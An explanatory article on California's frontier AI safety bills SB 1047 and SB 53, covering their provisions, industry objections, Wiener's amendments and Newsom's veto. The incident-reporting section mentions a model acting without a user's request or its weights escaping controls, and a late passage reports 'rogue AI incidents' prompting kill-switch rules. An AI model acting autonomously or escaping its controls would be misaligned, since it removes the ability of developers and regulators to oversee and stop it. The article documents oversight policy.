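# Scott Wiener and the AI labs: the disputes over California's SB 1047 and SB 53

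## What would SB 1047 have required of AI developers?

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill that would have made developers of the largest AI models take precautions against catastrophic harm. It concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic. Both houses of the Legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. A narrower successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025.

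Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote both bills. He introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and the youth organisation Encode Justice sponsored it.

Wiener objected that the labs' safety promises were voluntary. Several developers had committed to safety evaluations and cybersecurity, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Introduces Legislation to Ensure Safe Development of Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence*, but Congress was "paralyzed" and President Biden's executive order on AI might not last. When the bill passed, Wiener described it in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* as a "light touch" measure that wrote the companies' own commitments into law. That description is only partly right, because for most of its life the bill also provided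 for a new regulator, sworn certificates and fines, none of which come with a voluntary commitment.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) is hard to summarise because it kept changing. LegiScan's list of its versions (2024) has twelve entries. The Senate passed the 16 May text by 32 votes to 1, and the Assembly amended it on 5 June, 20 June and 3 July. Google, Meta and Anthropic wrote their letters about the bill that summer, Anthropic after the 3 July text was published. That text is the best one to compare with the companies' objections, though it differs on several points from the one the Senate passed.

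### Covered models and critical harms

SB 1047's main duties would have fallen on developers of "covered models". Until 2027, that meant models trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and more than $100 million worth of computing at average cloud prices. Encode Justice told legislators that no public model yet met this definition.

The 5 June version of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) added the cost test, after the Senate had voted. The Senate's text covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model trained with enough compute to match what 10^26 operations could achieve in 2024. As training methods improved, smaller and cheaper runs would have reached that level of performance, so the Senate's definition would have covered more developers. Under the Assembly's definition, falling compute prices could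 leave a model uncovered.

SB 1047 set a separate threshold for fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new data. Anyone who used 3 × 10^25 or more operations to fine-tune a covered model would have become the developer of a new covered model. Below that threshold, the altered copy would have been a "covered model derivative". The original developer's tests and safeguards would have had to account for such copies, even those made by strangers, a requirement the companies would object to.

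The harms in question were "critical harms", and the bill listed four kinds:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model gave precise instructions;
- harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in a way that would be a crime if a person did it;
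- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

Harm did not count if it came from information that people could already get elsewhere, or from a covered model combined with other software when the model had not materially contributed to the harm. The definitions did not specify a number for "mass casualties", and the courts would have had to decide much of what the fourth item covered.

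### The developer's duties

Developers would have had to do much of the work before training a model. They would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated attackers, and write a safety and security protocol, their plan for testing the model for catastrophic risks and limiting them. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though the bill did not require full or practical certainty. It also had to specify in advance the tests the developer would run and the results that would be good enough, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. A senior employee would have been responsible for the protocol, and the state would have received a copy.

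Before training began, the developer would also have needed the means to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training, the model itself and every derivative under the developer's control. The requirement of control mattered for open models, which anyone can download and modify. A downloaded copy counted as a derivative, but a copy on somebody else's computer was outside the developer's control. In its analysis of the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection therefore assured the open-source community that the models it downloaded would contain no "immutable kill switch".

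The version the Senate passed exempted developers from most of these duties if they could reasonably exclude the possibility that a model had, or came close to having, a hazardous capability. An earlier form of this "limited duty exemption", the "positive safety determination", appears in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024). The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June, so the full set of duties then applied to every covered model. The Senate's version had also barred developers from even starting to train a model while an unreasonable risk remained, but the July version loosened this to bar only use and release.

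Before using or releasing a model, a developer would have had to assess whether it could cause or enable a critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. The developer would also have had to make sure, as far as reasonably possible, that people could trace the model's actions back to it. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not have used the model commercially or publicly, or offered it to others. The developer would have made the first judgement of what was unreasonable, and would not have needed a state licence.

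Within 30 days of a model's first release, and every year after that, the developer would have had to certify to the state, under penalty of perjury, that it had complied with the bill. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to sign the annual certificate, which had to describe the critical harms the model might reasonably cause and the risk that the developer's safety protocol would fail to prevent them. From 2028, an outside auditor would have checked compliance each year. Perjury is a felony in California, and the Senate's fiscal analysts allowed for the cost of imprisoning people for it.

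The developer would have had to report a safety incident within 72 hours of learning of it or having good reason to believe it had occurred. An event would have counted as an incident if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. Such events could include a model acting without a user's request, the theft or escape of its weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make up the model), or a serious failure of the controls around it.

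Under SB 1047, a developer could not have stopped employees from going to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, or punished them for it, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the safety rules or that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Reports of such a risk would have been protected even if the model was too small for the safety rules to apply and the company had broken no law. Contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks would have had the same protection. Developers would also have had to provide an anonymous internal channel for complaints and give the person complaining a monthly update.

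### The regulator, the cloud providers and CalCompute

The certificates and incident reports would have gone to a new state office, the Frontier Model Division. A five-member Board of Frontier Models would have supervised the Division, with one seat each for the open-source community, the AI industry and academia, and two for appointees of the Legislature. The Division would have published summaries of the certificates and anonymised incident reports, issued guidance, charged fees and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. Its only power of real consequence would have been to reset the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. Only the Legislature could have changed the $100 million floor. State officials estimated that the Division and its Board would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run.

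SB 1047 would also have placed duties on cloud providers, since a developer may rent computers instead of owning them. These duties would have applied to any operator of a computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in under twelve days. When a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, the operator would have had to establish who the customer was, how it was paying and what it wanted the machines for. The operator would also have had to assess whether the customer meant to train a covered model, keep the records for seven years, and be able to shut off the resources in use.

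The last large piece, CalCompute, would have been a public computing cluster for research on safe AI, open to start-ups, academics and community groups. Economic Security California Action argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled access to the computing power and large models that smaller competitors needed. For the same reason, the bill would have required cloud operators and the developers of covered models to publish uniform prices. CalCompute was the least certain part of the plan because it depended on funding in a later state budget. The Department of Technology expected to spend about $7.5 million in the first year, mostly on consultants, when the state faced a structural deficit in the tens of billions. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, commended CalCompute although it opposed the bill.

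### Who could sue, and for how much

The bill would have let the Attorney General sue over any provision and the Labor Commissioner sue over the whistleblower rules. It gave members of the public no right to sue under it, but it did not affect their claims under other laws. An employee who suffered retaliation could have asked a court for a temporary order.

One of the most disputed points was when the Attorney General could sue. Under the July text, a developer broke the law as soon as it failed in any of its duties, and a court could fine it for violations on or after 1 January 2026 even if no one had been harmed. This power to penalise inadequate precautions before an accident is called pre-harm enforcement. Stronger orders, to shut down or delete a model, required that the model had already caused harm or that there was an imminent threat to public safety.

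In a public letter quoted in Goldman (2024), *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, Wiener insisted that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer skipped its safety evaluation or took no steps against catastrophic risk "and if a catastrophe then occurs". The letter understated the bill on this point, because neither the June texts nor the July text made fines depend on a catastrophe.

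SB 1047 would have let a court fine a developer up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model for a first violation and up to 30% for any later one. The bill would have covered a model trained from scratch only if it cost more than $100 million to train, so the maximum fine for such a model would have been more than $10 million for a first violation and more than $30 million for a later one.

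These figures apply to the texts of 5 June, 20 June and 3 July. The version the Senate passed applied the same percentages to the total non-labour cost of developing the model, which would usually be a larger amount. The Assembly committee's analysis of 18 June still gave the Senate version's basis, although the bill had changed two weeks earlier, which may be why accounts of the penalties disagree.

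### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Reports also disagree about the Assembly's final vote on SB 1047. The official roll call in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024) shows 48 to 16, with no vote recorded for another 15 members. The Senate approved the Assembly's changes a day later. Wiener's office announced that vote as 29 to 9, but the roll call lists 30 members in favour.

- 7 February 2024: Wiener introduces SB 1047.
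- 21 May 2024: the Senate passes it, 32 to 1.
- 5 June to 3 July 2024: the Assembly amends it three times, adding the $100 million cost test and removing the limited duty exemption.
- 19 and 22 August 2024: the Assembly amends it again, after Anthropic's proposals.
- 28 August 2024: the Assembly passes it, 48 to 16.
- 29 August 2024: the Senate approves the final text, 30 to 9.
- 29 September 2024: Newsom vetoes it.
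- June 2025: a working group that Newsom convened after the veto publishes its final report. Wiener's new bill, SB 53, sets out to follow its recommendations, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *CalCompute* (2025).
- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a year to the day after the veto.

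## What did OpenAI, Google and Meta object to, and how did Wiener answer?

The three companies opposed SB 1047 for different reasons. Meta objected to the duties in the bill, Google warned that the bill would make California a bad place to build AI, and OpenAI wanted the federal government to make the rules. Wiener replied publicly to Meta and OpenAI, but he seems to have made no separate reply to Google. Much of his answer is in three longer letters: an open letter to AI developers in May 2024, one to the start-up incubator Y Combinator and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in July, and one to Representative Zoe Lofgren in August.

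### Meta: missing standards and open models

Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, wrote to Wiener in June 2024. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Sherman shared the aim of developing capable models safely but said the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". No benchmarks existed for the safety tests it required, and industry and governments were still working out which ones to use.

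Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, made the same objection in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). Wiener answered her on the bill's website, in Safe Secure AI's *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). He cited draft guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, and the safety commitments AI companies had made at a summit in Seoul. He argued that if legislators waited for the standards to become completely clear, they would never legislate.

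Sherman was right about the state of the science, since neither a draft nor a set of promises is a benchmark. But the bill would have let developers set their own tests instead of requiring them to pass an official one. The problem was that a court might later disagree with their choices, and the bill explained "reasonable assurance" mainly by saying that it did not mean certainty, as Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained in a letter of 2 August.

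In *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Safe Secure AI, 2024), Wiener had already answered the complaint that SB 1047 was vague. He pointed out that developers of any size already had a legal duty to take reasonable care, and that anyone harmed by a model could already sue. He thought SB 1047 was clearer than this existing law. The comparison is fair for lawsuits after an accident, but ordinary negligence law does not fine a company for poor precautions before an accident happens.

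Sherman's other complaint concerned open models. Meta publishes the weights of its Llama models, which people had downloaded more than 300 million times by August 2024, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*. Meta cannot take back a downloaded copy or see what people do with it, but SB 1047 would still have held the company responsible for safeguards on many modified copies. Meta's letter called these duties "disproportionate obligations on model developers", as Government Technology's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California's AI Regulations* reported. The company expected the bill to make developers publish fewer models, which would hurt the start-ups that build products on them.

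Wiener replied the same day that the bill did not cover start-ups or ban open sourcing. Both statements were accurate, but a start-up with no duties under the bill could still lose its supply of free models.

In his letters, Wiener gave a better answer on shutdown, explaining that the duty did not extend to copies outside the developer's control. Andreessen Horowitz disputed this because the bill applied the words "controlled by a developer" only to derivatives, not to the covered model itself. But a downloaded copy counted as a derivative even if nobody had modified it, so Wiener's argument was stronger.

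Wiener's case was weaker on modified copies. The original developer remained responsible for any copy fine-tuned with less than about 30% of the compute needed to train the smallest covered model. Even the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose analysis favoured the bill, doubted that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning. According to leaked figures, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Yet OpenAI had reported that fine-tuning starts to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, which the committee put at roughly 200,000 tokens. On those figures, someone could do that with about one 65-millionth as much data as the model was trained on. The committee's remedy was to let the new regulator adjust the threshold.

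In the open letter, Wiener argued that open developers would have little to do beyond testing, because the most powerful models of the day had no such dangerous capabilities and the next generation probably would not either. But if a model did turn out to be dangerous, the bill would probably have favoured closed developers. A company that keeps its weights private can monitor users and cut them off, while anyone who downloads the weights can try to remove the safeguards. A developer might therefore have been allowed to sell access to a model whose weights it could not lawfully publish.

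Whether that is a flaw depends on how dangerous open models are likely to become. Lofgren cited a July 2024 report in which the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency, advised the government to monitor open models but not yet restrict them. She acknowledged that the risks might justify the bill's precautions, but thought the evidence so far suggested otherwise.

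Other defenders of open models were more willing to negotiate than Meta. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) told Wiener in August that the bill had "significant room to be improved". That month, Kevin McKinley, Meta's state policy manager, called it "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix", according to the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024).

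### The start-up investors and the claim about jail

Y Combinator circulated a letter, signed by more than 130 start-up founders, warning that developers could go to jail "simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software". Wiener called this "categorically false" in Safe Secure AI's *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). The only crime in question was perjury, which requires knowingly lying under oath, so an honest mistake about what a model might do would not have counted.

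Andreessen Horowitz conceded most of this in its reply. It still worried that executives would have to swear to rough estimates, such as the size of the harm a model might cause, and that their lawyers would tell them to list every conceivable risk. That is a reasonable objection to the sworn certificate, but it is much weaker than Y Combinator's claim. Amendments in August removed the perjury penalty.

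Wiener also insisted that a $100 million threshold would catch only large labs. Andreessen Horowitz answered that some of its own start-ups had raised more than that to train models, and that the bill set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, which was true of the July text. But the firm was wrong to warn that at least three existing models already exceeded the fine-tuning threshold. Those models had used more than 3 × 10^25 operations in their original training, whereas the threshold counted only the operations used to fine-tune a covered model.

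### OpenAI: leave it to Washington

In a letter of 21 August 2024, a week before the Assembly's final vote, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon (2024), supported developing frontier models safely but argued that only the federal government should regulate them. He wrote that the risk of AI helping someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon was a matter of national security. Federal agencies had the expertise to deal with it, he argued, and states would compete with them for a small number of experts. He also preferred one set of federal policies to "a patchwork of state laws", and thought it would help the United States stay ahead of China. States, he said, could still legislate on subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring. Two days later, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) also called for a national approach in its *Floor Alert* and told legislators that no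 amount of clarification could fix the bill.

Wiener replied the same day in a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047*, saying that OpenAI's letter "doesn't criticize a single provision" of the bill. This was not strictly true, because Kwon named the safety and security protocols, the Attorney General's enforcement role and the Board of Frontier Models, which had survived the August amendments although the Frontier Model Division had not. He objected to them, however, because they gave a state responsibility for national security. He did not argue that the tests were too hard, the fines too high or the compute threshold too low. Wiener therefore had a point, but he could not have satisfied OpenAI by changing the duties, since its objection applied to any state law on catastrophic risk.

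Wiener replied to the argument for federal rules that Congress had not acted. He had told Lofgren that, apart from banning TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology legislation since the days of the floppy disk. That was an exaggeration, since Lofgren's committee had helped to write the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, one of the first federal AI laws. However, according to a letter from the House Science Committee Democrats, members of Congress defended their record to the Assembly's Speaker on 19 August by citing work that included meetings of a House task force and fifteen hearings since 2019, though hearings place no duties on developers.

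OpenAI's list of federal efforts had a similar weakness. Kwon pointed to voluntary commitments, President Biden's executive order and three bills before Congress. He said one bill would back the new US AI Safety Institute, another would widen access to research resources, and the third concerned education and the workforce. None of the bills would have replaced the duties in SB 1047. Wiener reminded Lofgren that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recommended a stricter approach than his to the Senate in 2023, which was to require developers of advanced models to have a licence.

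Wiener answered the national security objection by saying that testing models for catastrophic capabilities would make the country safer. That may well be right, but Kwon had asked who was competent to oversee the tests. A stronger reply would have been that SB 1047 required little expertise from the state at first, because developers would have tested their own models and needed no licence. But California would have needed experts later to decide which precautions were unreasonable and to defend that judgement in court.

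### Would companies have left California, or withheld their models?

Google warned legislators in a letter quoted by The Markup that SB 1047 would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment". Meta and OpenAI also predicted that companies or their engineers would leave. Fortune (2024) reported that Wiener, in his answer to OpenAI, dismissed this as a "tired argument" because the bill would apply to companies that served Californians wherever they were based. He had also reminded start-up founders that the technology industry made the same threat over California's 2018 privacy law and then stayed.

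Andreessen Horowitz replied that companies do leave California, citing the moves of Tesla's and Hewlett Packard Enterprise's headquarters to Texas and the loss of technology jobs in San Francisco and San Jose between 2022 and 2023. These examples are weak evidence of how a safety law would affect a few very large developers. The firm made a more serious legal argument about Wiener's repeated description of SB 1047 as covering any developer "doing business in California", pointing out that the bill contained no such condition.

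The June text supports Andreessen Horowitz, which concluded that a developer could escape SB 1047 by leaving California because courts presume that a state's laws stop at its borders. The text defined a developer as a person who trains a covered model, or fine-tunes one with enough compute, and did not mention California. The state's privacy law, which Wiener gave as his model, expressly applies to companies that do business in the state. Wiener presented the question as settled, but his bill left it to the courts. A court might have given him the result he wanted by treating sales to Californians as a sufficient link to the state.

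Andreessen Horowitz also argued that the bill would burden interstate trade so heavily that it violated the Constitution. This argument is hard to reconcile with the firm's claim that developers elsewhere would be exempt. The firm cited a 2023 Supreme Court case about pork to show that such challenges remain possible, but the Court upheld California's rule in that case.

Companies could also withhold their models instead of moving. Kwon quoted Lofgren's warning that they might "simply not release models in California". Lofgren gave the example of Meta, which had decided not to release its advanced multimodal models (those that handle images as well as text) in the European Union. Wiener's point about headquarters does not address this warning, since a company can stay in San Francisco and still refuse to sell a product there.

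His letter to Lofgren came closer. He wrote that a company could avoid the bill only by doing no business at all in California. If he was right, a developer would have gained little by withholding a single model from the state, because the duties applied to training and to release anywhere. Meta had more to gain by withholding its models from Europe, because European rules mostly govern what companies offer there. Wiener did not spell out this argument, however, and it relied on the same condition that was missing from the bill. A developer might also have kept a model out of California to reduce the chance that it would cause harm there.

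### Federal rules and preemption since 2025

In his open letter on Safe Secure AI, Wiener wrote that he would be "very happy" to see binding federal rules, even though they would probably override his bill. Since then, the federal government has put more effort into stopping state rules than into writing its own.

President Trump revoked Biden's executive order in January 2025, which removed one of the federal safeguards OpenAI had cited. That spring the House of Representatives passed a budget bill, H.R. 1, that would have suspended enforcement of state AI laws for ten years. California's House Democrats protested that this would "decimate the good work" of California and other states. Eight members of the delegation had asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 the previous summer, though a member could think SB 1047 a bad law and still want states to be free to pass better ones. The Senate removed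 the moratorium in July 2025 by 99 votes to 1.

In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked officials to propose a federal law that would preempt them. The order could not repeal a state law by itself, and SB 53 took effect the following month.

OpenAI continued to argue for federal standards, and told Newsom in 2025 that AI labs should not have to comply with any others, according to the interview *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*. In the same interview, Wiener explained why he did not trust Washington to provide federal standards. By the second half of 2026, New York and Illinois also had frontier safety laws. Several states now had such laws, as OpenAI had predicted, but they would form a damaging patchwork only if their requirements conflicted. In the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's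 *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, Wiener and two legislators behind the New York and Illinois laws then asked the leading developers to agree to pace their work on more powerful models until safety research caught up, and to let independent parties verify that they were doing so.

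## What did Wiener change after Anthropic's proposals, and why did Newsom still veto the bill?

Anthropic, the San Francisco company that develops the Claude models, thought SB 1047 was worth amending but would not support it as written. On 23 July 2024, its state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, sent a "Support if Amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee. In it, Anthropic (2024) agreed with Wiener that AI models would probably soon be able to cause catastrophic harm and that companies had too little incentive to prevent it. The company promised to support the bill if the Legislature made all the changes Anthropic proposed.

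### Anthropic's proposal: liability after a catastrophe

Anthropic wanted to reduce the bill to what it called its "safety core". A company that spent more than $100 million on training a model would have to publish a safety and security protocol, but could decide what the protocol contained. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if the company had no protocol, failed to follow the one it had or made materially false statements about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent.

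If a catastrophe occurred, a court would consider the quality of the protocol when deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care. A developer whose poor protocol had contributed to the catastrophe would share the liability, even if somebody else had misused the model. Anthropic contrasted this with the case of a terrorist who uses a laptop to plan an attack. Courts would not blame the laptop's manufacturer, which has no realistic way to prevent the attack, but a developer can train a model to refuse to help. Here Anthropic accepted much of the responsibility for other people's misuse that Meta had resisted.

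Anthropic's main argument against earlier enforcement was that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own protocol, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was the first in the industry and less than a year old. The company's leaders, including the chief executive, had spent months drafting it but still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. Anthropic argued that state officials, who had never built a frontier model, might require precautions that were burdensome or useless.

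Anthropic also expected its plan to appeal to people who doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe, because they could ignore the risk "at their own peril". This is a weak point in the proposal, because a catastrophe would mostly harm other people.

*Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that the proposal would remove the bill's main means of preventing a catastrophe. Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sued a developer over a grossly inadequate testing plan before anyone was hurt.

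One commenter on the post argued that liability might not be enough. A developer worth $5 billion can pay for $1 billion of damage, so the prospect of paying should make it careful. But if its model contributes to a catastrophe costing $400 billion, the developer can pay for only a small part, and liability beyond what it can pay gives it no further reason to be careful. The commenter preferred penalties for creating the risk, like those nuclear plants face for unsafe practices even when no accident follows. Another commenter suggested compulsory insurance.

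This objection is strongest for the very large harms that SB 1047 was meant to prevent. It would matter less if smaller disasters came first and made developers more careful, but a legislature could hardly rely on that. Anthropic's worry about ignorant regulators was also reasonable. The LessWrong post acknowledged that early enforcement could impose unjustified costs, and it asked who would judge the quality of a protocol after a catastrophe, since courts have no AI safety experts of their own.

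### What changed in August

Wiener announced his amendments on 15 August, when the Appropriations Committee passed the bill. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, described them in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the final text the Legislature sent to Newsom.

| Subject | Anthropic's request | The bill as passed |
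|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Division | Abolish it and let the existing Government Operations Agency raise the thresholds for covered models | Mostly met. The Division went, but the agency took over its guidance and compute thresholds and gained power to make binding rules for auditors. A Board of Frontier Models, now with nine members instead of five, had to approve them |
| Lawsuits before harm | Allow them only over a missing or neglected protocol, false statements about it, or an imminent catastrophe | Partly met. Developers faced fines for safety violations only if these caused harm or an imminent threat, but the Attorney General could seek a court order earlier |
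| Legal standard of care | Make the protocol's quality a factor in judging "reasonable care" after a catastrophe | Met. "Reasonable care" also replaced "reasonable assurance" as the developer's general duty |
| Perjury | Remove it | Met. A senior officer would have signed an ordinary statement of compliance |
| Cloud customer checks | Remove them | Refused |
| Whistleblowers | Protect only direct employees, and only when they report false statements or breaches of the protocol | Mostly refused. Contractors kept their protection, but no longer needed complaint systems of their own |
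| Fine-tuning | Treat the result as a new model only if fine-tuning cost more than $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever was greater | Partly met. The bill added a $10 million minimum to the existing compute threshold |
| Incident reports | Allow 15 days | Refused. The deadline stayed at 72 hours |

Wiener's most important change was to allow fines for safety violations only when there was harm or an imminent risk to public safety. This was in one way milder than Anthropic's plan, which would still have let the state penalise a developer just for not publishing a protocol.

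The amended bill would have let the Attorney General sue if a developer's violation caused an injury, property damage or a theft, even if the harm was not catastrophic. Silicon Republic's *California amends AI safety bill after Anthropic suggestions* reported instead that the Attorney General could sue only after a catastrophic event, apart from asking a company to stop a dangerous operation.

The final text's rules on court orders no longer mentioned shutdown or deletion, but they also dropped the July text's requirement of harm or an imminent threat, so the Attorney General could have asked for an order over any violation. Calvin pointed out that California courts grant such orders only when an act threatens irreparable injury, which would have limited this power in practice.

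The bill also became stricter about outside audits. Developers would have needed one every year from 2026, two years earlier than in the July text. They would have had to publish the auditor's report and, as Anthropic had suggested, their protocols, with any sensitive parts removed from both.

The new $10 million minimum for fine-tuning protected small companies that adapted somebody else's model. Anthropic's rule would have set the minimum at 10% of the original model's cost, which is also $10 million for a $100 million model but $100 million for a $1 billion model.

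The $10 million figure also led to an apparent drafting mistake. The final text counted a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this meant that the original developer's duties towards derivatives would not have applied to the cheaply modified copies Meta had worried about. A court might have rejected that reading, because the developer's protocol still had to address the risks of later modifications.

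Wiener also dropped the uniform pricing rules and let developers record their specific tests before releasing a model instead of before training it. He kept the vague category of "other grave harms", which Anthropic had wanted to remove. Another amendment widened the bill slightly. Information that only a specialist could find no longer counted as publicly available, so a developer could be responsible if its model assembled instructions for a biological weapon from obscure virology papers.

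Wiener said that he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments". Russell Wald, deputy director of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, told the Los Angeles Times that they were "more about optics than substance" and did little for universities and the open-source community. Wald was too dismissive about enforcement, since the original bill had relied heavily on fines that could be imposed before any harm occurred. His criticism was stronger on open models, because although the $10 million minimum helped people who modified them, a company that published a covered model still had to guard against misuse by strangers.

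### Anthropic's second letter

On 21 August, the day OpenAI announced its opposition, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom. The new version was about halfway between the original bill and the one Anthropic had proposed, and Anthropic (2024) now believed the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". Amodei added that the company was not certain, and he did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

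He was most confident that the bill would make developers more honest about safety. Some still had no safety protocol, others had been vague about theirs, and nothing stopped a company from misleading the public about its test results. He also thought that linking liability to the quality of a company's protocol would encourage investment in safety research.

Amodei's doubts were mainly about the parts of the bill that still allowed enforcement before any harm occurred. The Government Operations Agency would write guidance that developers did not have to follow, but it would also write binding rules for the auditors who checked whether developers had taken reasonable care. Amodei feared that these rules might make the guidance compulsory. He was also uneasy about the Attorney General's power to seek court orders, and repeated his company's complaints about the customer checks, the 72-hour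 deadline and the whistleblower rules. He expected the burden to be manageable if officials used their powers with restraint.

Amodei disagreed with OpenAI about waiting for federal regulation. He wrote that the federal government might in theory be the best regulator of national security risks, but he doubted that Congress would act in time. He expected serious misuse of AI to become possible within one to three years, and thought detailed safety rules might make sense in two or three. By those estimates, serious misuse could become possible before anyone knew enough to write the rules, which is a good argument for requiring some kind of protocol in the meantime.

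### Newsom's objections

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) first objected that a model's size was a poor measure of its danger. SB 1047 applied only to the largest and most expensive models. He warned that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous or more so.

Newsom was right that neither the amount of computation nor its cost shows what a model can do. The state could have changed the compute threshold from 2027, but the $100 million minimum would still have excluded cheaper models, however dangerous they were. A later disclosure strengthened this part of his case. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year, including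 some that advanced the frontier, had used less computation than SB 1047's original threshold of 10^26 operations.

But these were general-purpose models from a leading developer, not the small, specialised ones Newsom had in mind. A lower threshold could cover them, and McCandlish said that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 operations since June. The disclosure therefore shows that a fixed number goes out of date quickly, not that regulators should ignore size. Before training starts, developers know roughly how much computation they will use, but they can test for dangerous abilities only once a model exists.

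Newsom also objected that SB 1047 applied regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He complained that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system.

That approach suits harms that depend on how an organisation uses AI, such as biased hiring decisions or leaks of medical records, but not the harms SB 1047 covered. A person could seek help with a biological weapon from the same general chatbot that others use to write emails, and nobody would have classified that chatbot as high-risk. Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar criticism in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, arguing that the state would have no way to enforce restrictions on use once a developer had built an unsafe system. Newsom also overstated the burden on basic functions, because the main duties fell on the model's developer and not on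 every business that used it.

Finally, Newsom wanted regulation to rest on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing. He mentioned the national security guidance the US AI Safety Institute was preparing and his administration's studies of threats to California's infrastructure. He also noted that in the previous 30 days he had signed more than a dozen bills about specific, known risks from AI.

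Starting from the same lack of knowledge, Anthropic had instead concluded that the state should require a protocol but leave its contents flexible. Newsom did not discuss this possibility or mention that SB 1047 already required developers to consider the Institute's guidance and required the state's own guidance to be consistent with it. The bill would have produced some of the evidence he wanted, since developers would have had to test their models, keep the results and pay for outside audits. His objection was fairer as a criticism of the 10^26 threshold, which the Legislature had chosen without a test of what models above it could do.

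### What Newsom conceded, and Wiener's reply

Newsom rejected several arguments the bill's opponents had used. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors should face severe consequences. He also disagreed with people who thought the state had no role in regulating national security risks. His position was close to the opposite of OpenAI's. He wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

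*Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that two years after the veto, alarm over rogue AI incidents led Newsom to order new safety rules that revived parts of the bill, including the "kill switch".

In a press release, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom had criticised the bill because it "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The two criticisms are in tension but compatible, because a rule based on the wrong measure can miss dangerous small models and also burden harmless large ones. The greater weakness in Newsom's message was that he did not say what measure he would use instead.

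Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill had no basis in evidence, because leading AI researchers had helped write it. Their involvement made the bill more credible but didn't show how the risks were developing, which was Newsom's question. Wiener addressed that more directly when he told KQED that people were already trying to cause the harms in the bill and that AI could make it easier for them. That is a reason to take the threat seriously, though it doesn't show how much the models of 2024 could help them.

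Wiener had a stronger case when he said that Newsom's criticisms had come too late. He said he would have welcomed them "when there was time to make changes to the bill". In mid-August, while the amendments were under way, Newsom's spokesperson had told the Los Angeles Times that the office did not usually comment on pending legislation and that the governor would consider the bill if it reached him. Newsom published his objections after the Legislature had finished work on the text.

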